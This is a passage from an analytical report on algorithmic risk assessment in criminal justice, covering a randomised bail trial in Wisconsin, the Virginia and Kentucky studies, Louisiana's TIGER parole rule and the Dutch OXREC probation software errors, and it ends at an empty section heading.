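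Researchers ran such a comparison at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, using the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor tool that New Jersey uses. At a first hearing, the judge either released the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demanded cash bail. The researchers calculated a recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge in a random half. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The table shows how often the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation.

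| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendation 70 percent of the time when they hadn't seen it, and seeing it raised the figure by only 5.6 percentage points, so the tool's influence explains little of the agreement. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 percent as the rate at which judges followed the advice, but that figure comes from hearings where the judge hadn't seen it.) The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2 percent without the recommendation and 25.6 percent with it.

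To find out whether the decisions got better, the researchers had to deal with the same gap in the data as in New York. Random assignment gets around part of this problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 100 people, 75 of whom would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Without the tool, the judge gives a signature bond to 60 of those 75 and needlessly demands cash from 15. With the tool, the judge gives one to 62 and needlessly demands cash from 13. The researchers can count the 60 and the 62 because those people went free and behaved well. They can't observe the 75, but random assignment makes that number about the same in both halves, so they can still tell that the tool reduced false positives by two.

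In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement from using the tool. The overall rate of wrong decisions was about the same with and without it, whether they looked at missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. An earlier analysis by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions. It found hints that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky, but no substantial effect on racial differences.

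The tool would have done worse than the judge if it had set bail alone. It was harsher and would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. This comparison is less certain because the tool did not set bail alone for any group in the trial, so the researchers could only calculate a range for the difference. Their main measure also gives needless cash bail the same weight as a signature bond that leads to a missed court date or a crime, which corresponds to setting *c* at 0.5 in the detention formula. Someone who thought a new violent crime was nine times as bad as needless cash bail might prefer the harsher tool.

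As in New Jersey, a separate local framework turns the scores into advice, so the recommendation also reflects more than a forecast. If that framework is too strict, the county can change it without changing the forecasts. The trial therefore doesn't contradict the New York simulation, in which a different and more complex algorithm ranked defendants better than judges did. The researchers also tested a large language model in place of the judge. It did worse too, but it dated from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far more capable.

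The trial covers one county, and the researchers describe their results as interim. Cash bail doesn't always lead to jail, since some people pay and go home. A judge who sees the recommendations in half of all cases might also apply what they learn to the other half, which would hide some of the tool's effect. Still, this is the first randomised trial of a risk tool in real court decisions, and it provides no evidence that showing judges a score makes their decisions more accurate.

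### Kentucky and Virginia

Statewide evidence is similar. Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose somewhat. Stevenson compared the periods before and after the law, so other changes at the time could have affected the figures.

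Virginia provides more direct evidence about sentencing. It introduced a risk tool in 2003 to help judges find low-risk offenders they could keep out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac, examines how judges used it. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often departed from the tool's advice and that its influence declined over time. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures. Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice implied, which suggests that judges' own bias played a part.

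Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The legislature had wanted roughly this trade-off. As in the New York simulation, the true increase in reoffending would be larger if judges had good reasons for imprisoning the people they did.

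Some studies are more favourable. Viljoen and colleagues, as described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, pooled 22 observational studies and found lower rates of both imprisonment and reoffending where courts used risk tools. The odds of imprisonment were 37 percent lower, which would reduce an imprisonment rate of 30 percent to about 21 percent. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and courts that adopt a tool to reduce imprisonment often take other steps with the same aim. Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak.

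Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing, and that there is no sign of judges relying on them too much. Their search wasn't exhaustive, and nearly all the evidence comes from a few American tools. Still, the evidence so far makes it look unlikely that judges simply obey the scores, which gives limited support to the premise in Loomis that judges keep making their own decisions. The Wisconsin justices' reasoning also required judges to know when a score was wrong, and there is much less evidence that they do.

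### When human review excuses a bad tool

Ben Green thinks this second kind of confidence is mostly misplaced. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two disputed kinds of risk tool. Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for.

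Green also argues that such policies can do harm. An agency can avoid defending a doubtful tool by saying that a human makes the final decision. If the tool then causes an injustice, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who failed to correct it. Loomis's case fits this description fairly well. Wisconsin had not validated COMPAS on its own population, and neither the lawyers nor the justices could explain how it worked. The justices allowed it largely because a judge would weigh it against other factors. If a score alone had determined sentences, they would have had to ask whether it was good enough to do so.

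A related argument, that a judge's discretion can't repair a faulty tool, depends on the judge and the tool having the same information. According to this argument, she will usually make things worse by overriding a tool that predicts better than she does, and the court shouldn't give her one that predicts worse. But the judge may know something decisive about one case, like Professor Glotz's broken leg, even if the tool is more accurate on average.

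Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which some judges used such knowledge well. A minority of the 62 judges made better bail decisions than the algorithm. These judges were significantly less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, though the address had little to do with whether they would cause trouble. The sample was small, but the result suggests that human review helps when the reviewer has extra information and knows which parts of it matter. A court can't tell which of its judges review cases this well unless it tracks their overrides.

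Green proposes moving the scrutiny earlier, to before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and show evidence that the planned oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the explanation and a democratic process had approved it. Under this standard, Wisconsin would have had to test COMPAS on its own offenders and find out how judges used the scores before any appeared in a sentencing report.

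Defenders of risk tools can object that nobody demands such evidence from judges, at least five of whom made systematic mistakes in New York. Keeping a useful tool out of use until its supporters have proved every point also harms people, who may be in jail because a judge guessed wrong. This is a fair objection to indefinite delay, but it is less persuasive against a trial like the one in Dane County, which let a court use the tool while testing it.

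A deeper reply to Green is that judges do more than correct forecasts. They also hear the defendant, decide how blameworthy he is and give reasons that a higher court can review. Human involvement could be worth keeping for these purposes even if it never made a prediction more accurate. The reply is strongest for sentencing, where prediction is only one of several considerations.

### Whether sentencing is a matter of prediction

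The Wisconsin Supreme Court named four purposes of a sentence: deterring crime, reforming the offender, giving him what he deserves and keeping him away from the public. A forecast of reoffending is directly relevant to keeping him away from the public and can help with reforming him, but it doesn't measure what he deserves. A woman who kills a violent husband may be very unlikely to commit another crime, while a habitual shoplifter is almost certain to, so if courts sentenced by risk alone, the shoplifter would spend longer in prison. The justices therefore called risk tools a poor fit for deciding the length of a sentence.

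A defendant's age can bring the purposes of sentencing into conflict. Young offenders are more likely to reoffend, so a risk tool gives them higher scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people are less responsible for what they do. In Virginia, judges often gave young defendants shorter sentences than their scores implied. The judges may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that a 19-year-old deserved less punishment anyway, but a researcher who looked only at reoffending would count many of these decisions as mistakes.

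Other common inputs raise a similar problem. In 2014 Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, warned courts against basing sentences on a defendant's education, economic background or neighbourhood. Such facts may help predict crime, but they don't make an offence more serious.

When a judge sentences an offender, she also condemns the offence on the public's behalf, which is an argument for meaningful public control over punishment. If the condemnation is to be the public's own, people must be able to learn the reasons for it, argue about them and change the rules through their representatives. A company's secret formula doesn't meet this condition, however accurate it is. Even a published formula may not be enough if no official understands the result and is prepared to defend it, because then nobody is really condemning the act.

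This argument counts against secrecy more than against automation. A legislature could debate a table of sentences, publish it and amend it after complaints, which would give voters more control than they have over a judge's private hunches. But a table fixes in advance how much each recorded fact matters, and a defendant may have something to say about his act that its drafters never considered, so someone has to be able to listen and respond. Software could still calculate a starting point from the published rules, if a judge then heard the defendant and explained why she kept to it or departed from it.

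Another argument is that nobody can say whether algorithms sentence better than judges without a theory of just punishment. Suppose a judge gives a robber five years and a program recommends four. Agreement with other judges can't settle which sentence is better. If the aim is to give offenders what they deserve, we need to know how many years a robbery deserves. Theories of desert usually hold that robbery deserves more than theft, but few say what sentence the scale should start from. If the aim is to prevent crime, we need to know how much crime the fifth year would prevent, and the evidence rarely gives a precise answer.

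Keeping the algorithm advisory doesn't avoid this problem, because a court still needs a standard for a good sentence to tell whether the advice improves its sentences. Even for risk scores, measuring accuracy isn't enough. A false positive that adds a year to a sentence does more injustice if the total exceeds what the offender deserves. Two tools that make the same number of errors can therefore do very different amounts of injustice.

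A court can compare sentencing programs without a complete theory of punishment. It can reject a program that gives life sentences for shoplifting. It can also check whether a program's advice reduces unexplained differences between judges, whether changing a defendant's race changes the sentence, and whether reoffending rises. A program that did well on all of these without lengthening sentences would have a strong case under most theories of punishment. These tests don't settle whether a robbery should lead to one year in prison, four or five.

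Many theories of punishment agree that there is a limit to what an offender deserves, which suggests a narrower role for forecasts. A judge could first set the longest sentence that the crime justifies, without seeing any score, and then use a low score only to shorten that sentence or replace it with supervision. Nobody would serve extra time because of a prediction. The Wisconsin justices approved a similar use of scores, to divert people from prison. Two equally guilty burglars could still serve different terms because one is older or has a steadier job, so a person who thinks that equal guilt requires equal punishment would reject this approach.

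## Louisiana's parole algorithm: a score that closes the hearing

The Wisconsin justices accepted COMPAS partly because a judge could always depart from its score. In Louisiana, since August 2024, only prisoners whom a computerised tool rates as low risk can get parole, and the others don't get a hearing at which anyone could depart from the score. Seven national experts told ProPublica, which investigated the rule with Verite News in 2025, that no other state uses risk scores to automatically bar a large part of its prison population from parole. Alabama's board also has a parole score, but *Alabama Parole Board Releases Revised Guidelines* (Alabama Board of Pardons and Paroles, 2025) describes it as a baseline that members weigh alongside the prisoner's file and hearing testimony.

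### A tool for deciding who needs help

The Louisiana tool is called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) built it with a $1.75 million grant from a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who helped create it, told ProPublica that prisons were supposed to flood the people most likely to reoffend with services such as addiction counselling, therapy and job training. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Award Information* describes a later grant, from 2017, to test TIGER and individual re-entry plans. That federal grant was meant to fund services for 1,000 people at moderate to high risk, so a moderate rating qualified a person for help in that project.

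TIGER replaced a 13-question form that was right 62 percent of the time, according to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021). The form rated most prisoners as medium risk, and the sociologist Ed Shihadeh, TIGER's other creator, said almost nobody got out as a result. The researchers built TIGER using 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana's prisons. LSU puts TIGER's accuracy at 80 percent or more, and the tool rated most prisoners as low risk.

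About 42 percent of people released in Louisiana went back to prison within five years, so a forecast that nobody would go back would have been right 58 percent of the time. An accuracy of 80 percent is a real improvement on that, but it still means one wrong forecast in five. Suppose TIGER sorted 100 people, 42 of whom would return to prison, and made ten errors of each kind. It would flag 42 people, ten of whom would have stayed out. Some of the other 32 might return only for breaking a curfew, because the Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections counts returns for violating the conditions of release as well as returns for new crimes.

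The department began using the ratings in parole decisions in 2018, and a low one could help a prisoner considerably. Law students at LSU cited low scores when they argued for their clients' release. An early score had helped Andrew Hundley, who went to prison at 15 for second-degree murder, win parole in 2016. A higher score hurt a prisoner's chances, but how much depended on the board members. Some refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high rating. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the board until 2024, told ProPublica that he cared more about a prisoner's disciplinary record and accomplishments.

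### What the 2024 law changed

Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 and called a special legislative session on crime. One of the resulting laws abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits an offence on or after 1 August 2024, as the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024) explains. The score rule is in a separate law and matters for people whose offences are older. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) sets out the new conditions for them. The board may grant parole only by a unanimous vote, and only if the prisoner

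- has committed no major disciplinary offence for 36 months,
- has completed 100 hours of pre-release programming, if his prison offers it,
- has completed treatment for substance abuse, if he needs it,
- has completed a literacy, education or job skills programme, and
- has a low-risk rating from a validated tool that the head of the corrections department has approved.

The low-risk clause was not entirely new. In the Louisiana Legislature's *SB No. 5*, the bill that became Act 11, it appears as the last item in an existing list of conditions. Before 2024, that list seems to have applied only when the board granted parole by a majority vote, so a prisoner with a moderate rating could apparently still get parole if every member of the panel agreed.

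Read literally, the law makes a low rating a condition for granting parole, not for holding a hearing. But the corrections department decides who is eligible for a hearing, and the Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *Parole Eligibility and Types of Parole* (2024) says the board has no authority over this. The department treats people rated moderate or high as ineligible. For everyone else, the decision still depends on individual circumstances. The board's *Parole Decisions* (2024), a policy issued seven weeks after the rule took effect, lists eight things for members to consider, including the crime, the prisoner's conduct, his plans for life outside and, last, the risk assessment.

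A TIGER rating can therefore rule out parole but not guarantee it. A prisoner rated moderate gets no hearing, while one rated low gets a hearing at which he may well be denied parole.

### Two men with the same rating

Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. His daughter had prepared a room for him in her New Orleans home. Two months before his hearing, scheduled for September 2024, prison officials told him by letter that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Past parole violations count heavily in the score, and Alexander had violated parole decades earlier by drinking and staying out after curfew.

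Alonzo Allen had a similar record and the same rating. In 2012 a court sentenced him to 40 years on several drug charges and for carrying a gun. He had lost parole twice before, and guards had written him up for contraband that included a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. But his hearing was in 2021, under the old rules. His warden told the board that Allen had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. One board member asked Allen whether the tool might be wrong about him, and he said he thought it was. The board voted unanimously to release him. When ProPublica spoke to him nearly four years later, he was sober, worked full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

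The warden's evidence was useful for a forecast, since a man who attends classes for no reward is probably serious about changing, but TIGER could not take it into account. Alexander's blindness and use of a wheelchair also bear on how dangerous he is, almost as plainly as the broken leg in Meehl's example, and none of the factors ProPublica lists covers them. Louisiana has a separate medical parole for people who are permanently disabled or dying, but the board considers only prisoners referred by the corrections department.

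Allen's success doesn't prove that his rating was wrong. If 40 people in a group of 100 will reoffend, 60 won't, and he may have been one of the 60. Testing whether the board chose well among moderate-risk prisoners would require comparing those it released with those it turned down, some years after both groups had left prison. The board could override the tool from 2018 to 2024, so those years supplied material for such a study. The new law ended the overrides, and the state no longer produces evidence that could show whether they were wise.

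According to the Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), about 23 percent of the people the board released returned to custody over five years, compared with nearly twice that share of everyone released. The gap presumably reflects both good choices by the board and eligibility rules that kept out prisoners with worse records. The published figures don't divide parolees by TIGER rating, so they can't show which contributed more.

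### How much of the fall is due to the score

About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, though some of them would be ineligible for parole regardless. Officials cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores between 1 August and 13 December 2024. Over roughly the same period, the state paroled about six people a month, down from 32 a month in 2023.

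The fall can't be attributed to the algorithm alone, because the same law required unanimous votes and a clean disciplinary record for three years instead of one, and Landry had appointed five of the board's seven members. A ProPublica follow-up gives totals for Landry's first two years in office and the two years before.

| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
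| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 | −60% |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 | −78% |
| Paroles per 100 hearings | 48 | 26 | −46% |

If the board had kept granting parole at its old rate, 714 hearings would have produced about 343 paroles. It granted 185, so stricter decisions at the hearings account for about 160 of the missing paroles. The score cannot explain these, because the prisoners had hearings. If anything, the grant rate should have risen after August 2024, since everyone who now reaches the board has a low-risk rating and a clean record. Tyrone Charles got a hearing after three decades in prison for armed robbery, but was denied parole because one member of a three-person panel voted no.

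The timing supports the same conclusion, because most of the drop from 32 paroles a month seems to have come before the score rule took effect in August 2024. The new members spent their first months in training, and the Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) states that hearings resumed only on 20 March. The board granted 71 paroles that year. At six a month, about 30 came after the rule took effect, which leaves about 41 for the four months or so of hearings before it, or roughly nine a month. This split is approximate because the monthly figures come from the corrections department and the yearly ones from the board. In 2025, with the rule in force all year, the board granted 114 paroles, again about nine a month.

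Seventy hearings were cancelled in four and a half months, or about 16 a month. They would have led to roughly eight paroles a month at the old success rate, or four at the new board's rate. The rule's true effect must be larger, because this count leaves out prisoners for whom officials never scheduled a hearing. The rule probably accounts for a good part of the fall in hearings, but the published numbers don't show how much is due to it rather than to the longer disciplinary period, the longer waits before a prisoner can reapply and the shrinking number of eligible people.

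### A backlog, public safety and an uneven board

State Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, defended it as a way to make parole more efficient. He told a committee in February 2024 that so many unrealistic petitions came before the board that the most deserving prisoners were not getting priority. ProPublica found that the board heard 40 percent fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016.

That finding weakens McMath's argument but doesn't refute it. The board could have held fewer hearings because it was working slowly, while its queue grew. Waiting times would settle the question. But Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, has said that a 2017 reform made many more people eligible and that hearings fell once the board had worked through them, which suggests that it was running short of candidates.

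Even a real backlog wouldn't require this rule. The board could have heard low-risk prisoners first and the others later, or the state could have released low-risk prisoners without a hearing, which would save as much of the board's time. The rule also costs money elsewhere. A year in a Louisiana prison costs about $37,000 per person, compared with about $2,200 for parole supervision, and the Louisiana Legislature's *SB5* (2024) marks the bill as one that would increase state spending. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) cites a prediction that the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034, but that forecast covers the abolition of parole for new offences as well as the score rule.

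The argument from public safety is stronger. People with higher ratings do reoffend more often, and they can't commit crimes in the community while they are in prison. However, most people the rule affects will leave before their sentences end anyway, through "good time", time off for good behaviour that the board can't refuse. In 2024, an average of 15,732 people were under supervision after good-time release, compared with 2,416 on parole. For people who will leave on good time, the score affects when they are released. Suppose the board would have paroled 100 moderate-risk prisoners two years earlier, and 40 of them would have reoffended at some point. Refusing them all adds 200 years of imprisonment, 120 of them served by people who would not have reoffended, and some of the 40 may still commit their crimes later.

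The board seems to recognise the problem. It now reviews people with moderate and high ratings before their good-time release and can add conditions to their supervision. This is a sensible use of TIGER, close to its original one, because it directs attention to the people who need it most. But these prisoners get an individual review only when it can no longer affect their release date.

Differences among board members are a good argument for fixed rules in general, but they don't help the case for Louisiana's rule much. Two of Landry's appointees voted for parole in only about 21 percent of cases, while the chair did so nearly twice as often. Officials assign members to panels at random, so a prisoner's chances depend on who is assigned. A score is the same whoever sits on the panel, but prisoners with low ratings still face a randomly assigned panel and now need a unanimous vote.

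### Old facts and a borrowed threshold

A forecast is equally accurate whatever officials use it for. If 40 percent of moderate-risk people return to prison, that is true whether the rating leads to a counselling course or a cancelled hearing. But the right threshold depends on the use. When a moderate rating led to extra services, a false positive meant that somebody took a class he didn't need. That harm, *c* in the detention formula, was small, so it made sense to set the threshold low and include many people. A false positive can now mean years in prison, which calls for a much higher threshold, but the law adopted the tool's existing category.

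The factors also suit the first purpose better. ProPublica reports that most of them describe the person's past, such as his crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and revoked paroles. These facts can identify who needs help, and they may well predict reoffending better than a certificate from a prison class. But, as with the Illinois tables, a score built on old facts gives prisoners little reason to change. Alexander said officials told him that nothing he did could change his score. The law still requires prisoners to behave well and complete programmes, yet someone with a moderate rating can meet every other condition and gain nothing towards parole. He can still earn good time, so some incentive remains.

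Using facts from a prisoner's past also carries past disadvantages into the score. Megan Stevenson told ProPublica that counting past employment "suggests that poor people should be less eligible for parole than wealthier people". She also noted that black and white Americans use illegal drugs at similar rates, but police arrest black people for it more often. Black people make up nearly two thirds of Louisiana's prisoners. Ratings broken down by race would show how large the effect is, but the state did not answer ProPublica's questions about bias.

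Deciding by risk alone can also favor people convicted of more serious crimes. When TIGER's creators examined the 15 years of releases, they found that none of the people convicted of second-degree murder had gone back to prison. A tool built on those data may allow a hearing for someone convicted of murder and deny one to someone who sold drugs. This can be sound as a forecast, but it would probably surprise many of the voters who wanted a tougher parole system.

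Setting the threshold by statute has some merit, because legislators voted on it in public, it applies to everyone, and voters can hold them responsible for it. But legislators required a "low" risk rating without specifying what level of risk counts as low. The corrections department chooses the tool, and the tool's design determines where low ends and moderate begins. A revision of TIGER could give or deny hundreds of people a hearing without any change in the law. If the statute had required, for example, a predicted risk below 30 percent, legislators would have had to defend that number, and a prisoner could have checked whether the tool met it.

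### Whether the rule punishes retroactively

The state has no general duty to offer parole, and the rule keeps nobody in prison beyond the sentence a judge imposed. In that respect it resembles the proposal to let low scores shorten a punishment and never let high ones lengthen it. But people like Alexander could already ask for parole when they committed their crimes, so a moderate score takes away a chance they had.

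The US Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that the Louisiana rule appears to do this, because courts have traditionally treated the opportunity for parole as part of a sentence and a prisoner can't improve his score through good behaviour. Even the Louisiana Parole Project, the organisation Hundley runs to work with parolees, had not expected the change to affect existing prisoners. Its *Our Perspective on Louisiana's 2024 Crime Special Session* (2024) assured people already eligible for parole that their eligibility would not change.

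Louisiana's Supreme Court ruled on a similar question in 2014, in *Paul Massey v. Louisiana Department of Public Safety & Corrections*. The legislature had withdrawn good time for certain offences after Massey committed his crimes but before his conviction. The court held that applying the new law to him was unconstitutional because it created a significant risk of prolonging his imprisonment.

The test in Massey's case was a significant risk of longer imprisonment, so Alexander wouldn't have to show that he would have been released. The state could argue that he can't show this, because parole was always up to the board, whereas Massey had earned a definite amount of time off. But before 2024 nearly half of all hearings ended in parole, and removing a chance of that size seems to create a significant risk. Alexander's argument would be weaker for a prisoner with a high rating, whose chances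 were presumably worse to begin with.

Legislators amended the same section of the parole law twice in 2025, but the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2* still requires a low-risk rating for parole. The board's published goals for the 2026 session include better notice to victims in medical parole cases and more alternatives to sending parolees back to prison, but not a change to the score rule.

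## Dutch probation advice: eight years of miscalculated risk

Critics of Louisiana's rule object mainly to how the state uses TIGER's ratings. The Dutch probation service had a more basic problem, because its software miscalculated risk. In 2018 the service began using OXREC (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) to help it advise prosecutors and judges. The service never applied the tool correctly, according to the Justice and Security Inspectorate's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026).

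### From thirteen answers to a courtroom

Dutch prosecutors, courts and prisons ask the probation service for advice about suspects and convicted people. A probation worker reads the file, talks to the person and to people around them, and completes a questionnaire on nine areas of the person's life, such as housing, money and addiction. The worker then enters thirteen facts into OXREC: sex, age, time in detention, whether the offence was violent, whether an earlier offence was violent, marital status, schooling, work, income, a neighbourhood score, alcohol abuse, drug abuse and psychological problems.

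Each answer moves a total up or down. In the version for violent reoffending, being a woman lowers the total by 1.364 and abusing drugs raises it by 0.4117. A formula turns the total into a percentage chance of reoffending within one year and within two. For general reoffending (any new offence), a chance below 30 percent counts as low, 30 to 50 percent as medium and above 50 percent as high. For violent reoffending, the cut-offs are 10 and 30 percent.

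The software copies the percentages and the category into the worker's report, and she then adds her own judgement. Her advice often concerns conditions such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places. According to the Dutch justice ministry's briefing *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), it also influences decisions on pretrial detention and the choice of sentence. The Inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mention an OXREC score, but Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments. The score is still advisory, since the worker can depart from it and the judge can depart from her advice.

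### Errors in the software

The risk tool OXREC had both an implementation error and poor validity. The software didn't calculate the formula its designers published, and the formula would have predicted badly for the people it was used on even if the software had calculated it correctly.

In the most serious implementation error, the software swapped OXREC's two formulas, using the one for people who have been in detention on people who hadn't, and vice versa. This overestimated the risk for people who had not been detained and underestimated it for those who had. EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026) reports that nearly half of Dutch ex-prisoners come into contact with the justice system again within two years, compared with about 34 percent of people given community service or probation supervision. Part of that gap exists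 because prisoners more often have a criminal record already.

The software also classified anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. Because of the swap, these people happened to get the formula for detainees, which was the right one. Correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong formula.

Finally, the software gave drug abuse a weight of 0.512 for general reoffending instead of the published 0.571. In a standard model of this type, the correct weight multiplies a person's rate of reoffending by about 1.77, and the wrong weight by about 1.67. A drug user whose correct risk was 51 percent would score about 49 percent, which moves him from high to medium risk.

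### A formula made for Swedish prisoners

OXREC would have been poorly suited to Dutch probation work even if the software had contained no errors. Researchers at the University of Oxford fitted it to data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch service applied it to prisoners, convicted people who never went to prison, and unconvicted suspects.

Before adopting the tool, the service asked its developers to validate it by comparing its predictions with what people later did. The developers used records of 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012 and checked both ranking and calibration.

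The usual measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. OXREC's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden but 0.68 in the Netherlands, a loss of more than a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people given a 20 percent risk of reoffending will reoffend. OXREC greatly overestimated the risk of Dutch offenders, so the developers lowered everyone's score by the same factor. This corrects the average but leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't improve the AUC. A better ranking would have required new weights based on Dutch data. Nobody calculated them, although the service had been collecting suitable data since 2018.

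The Dutch version also defines eleven of its thirteen inputs differently from the Swedish original. In the Swedish original, a person counted as employed if he had at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also counts volunteering and caring for one's children. A weight that suits the Swedish definition may therefore be wrong for the Dutch one.

The original tool had two further inputs, serious mental illness and migration background. The Dutch validation data contained nothing about serious mental illness, so the Dutch version assumes that no one has it. A probation worker cannot record that a client has psychoses, and that client's score comes out too low. The service left out migration background because using it would have broken the constitution's ban on discrimination. Instead, the software gives everyone 30.75 percent of the weight for a migration background,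 which is the share of the Swedish prisoners who had one. The Inspectorate explains that this shortcut works for estimates about a whole population but produces errors for individuals. Dropping an input properly requires recalculating all the other weights.

### How many scores were wrong

The Inspectorate ran a simulation to measure the combined effect of the software errors and the two missing inputs. It calculated each score twice, once as the developers intended and once as the Dutch software calculated it.

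| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The category for general reoffending was therefore wrong in about 21 percent of cases, and the category for violent reoffending in about 6 percent. The error rate was lower for violent reoffending because the two swapped formulas differ less there.

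These figures are shares of possible input combinations, not of people. According to an appendix to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Inspectorate generated every combination, more than 2.9 million in all, and compared the two results for each. The appendix describes no weighting by how common a combination is, so a married woman with a high income and two years in detention seems to count as much as an unmarried young man without a job. The simulation contained no real people, yet Security Management's trade-press article *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* reports that the service misjudged the risk in about a quarter of its advice.

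This could distort the results considerably. If serious mental illness was one of the simulated inputs, about half of the simulated people had it, far more than in any plausible caseload, and leaving it out lowers each of their scores. Time in detention may matter even more. OXREC sorts it into four lengths, three of which are six months or longer, and the swap made scores too low for people in those three. That may partly explain why 75 percent of the simulated scores for general reoffending were too low. If most of the service's real cases involve people who were never detained, more of the real scores may have been too high than too low.

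The Inspectorate's "correct" version also appears to include migration background. If so, some of the 21 percent comes from the decision not to score people by their origins, which few would call a mistake. The simulation shows that the errors were large enough to matter, but the share of real people placed in the wrong category could be higher or lower than 21 percent. The service could find the actual share by recalculating the scores in its own files.

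### What probation workers did with the scores

An advisory score does less harm if the people who use it can tell when it is wrong. The service's training material says that OXREC only supplements a worker's judgement, but a speaker on its training podcast told workers that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. That was probably unfair to them. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians often do about as well as formulas, and OXREC's AUC of 0.68 was not very far above chance, which is 0.5.

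The podcast also covered what to do when a worker thinks the risk is medium but OXREC rates it low. She could check whether the percentage was only a point or two below the medium category and adjust her judgement accordingly. In the simulation, scores for general reoffending were off by about five points on average, so a gap of one or two points meant very little.

In 2023 and 2024, workers' final judgements matched OXREC's result in 78 percent of cases. This alone doesn't show that they deferred to it, since judges in Dane County agreed with their tool 70 percent of the time without seeing its output. Other evidence suggests deference more strongly. Workers saw the score immediately before the software asked for their own judgement, and they had to give reasons for departing from it. The Inspectorate interviewed five workers and heard that the score counted as much as their own assessment,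 left them with less to think through and justify, and sometimes settled doubtful cases. Some also said that they still had to justify their assessment fully and could depart from the score. Five interviews are not many, but a 2021 study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam also found that the score and the criminal record influenced workers' judgements most.

Probation workers disagreed with OXREC in 22 percent of cases, but nobody has checked whether those were the cases it got wrong. Workers were badly placed to notice errors, because the software didn't show them how much each answer contributed to the result and their training didn't explain for whom the tool was less reliable.

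Risk labels caused a separate problem because they mean different things in different tools. The service uses three other tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, and the Inspectorate found no errors in how the software calculates their individual scores. But in one of them, STATIC-99R, "high" risk starts at 19.6 percent, whereas in OXREC's general score it starts at 50 percent. Workers see only the label and the points for STATIC-99R, not the percentage, so they can easily mistake two very different risks for the same one.

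### Neighbourhood and income

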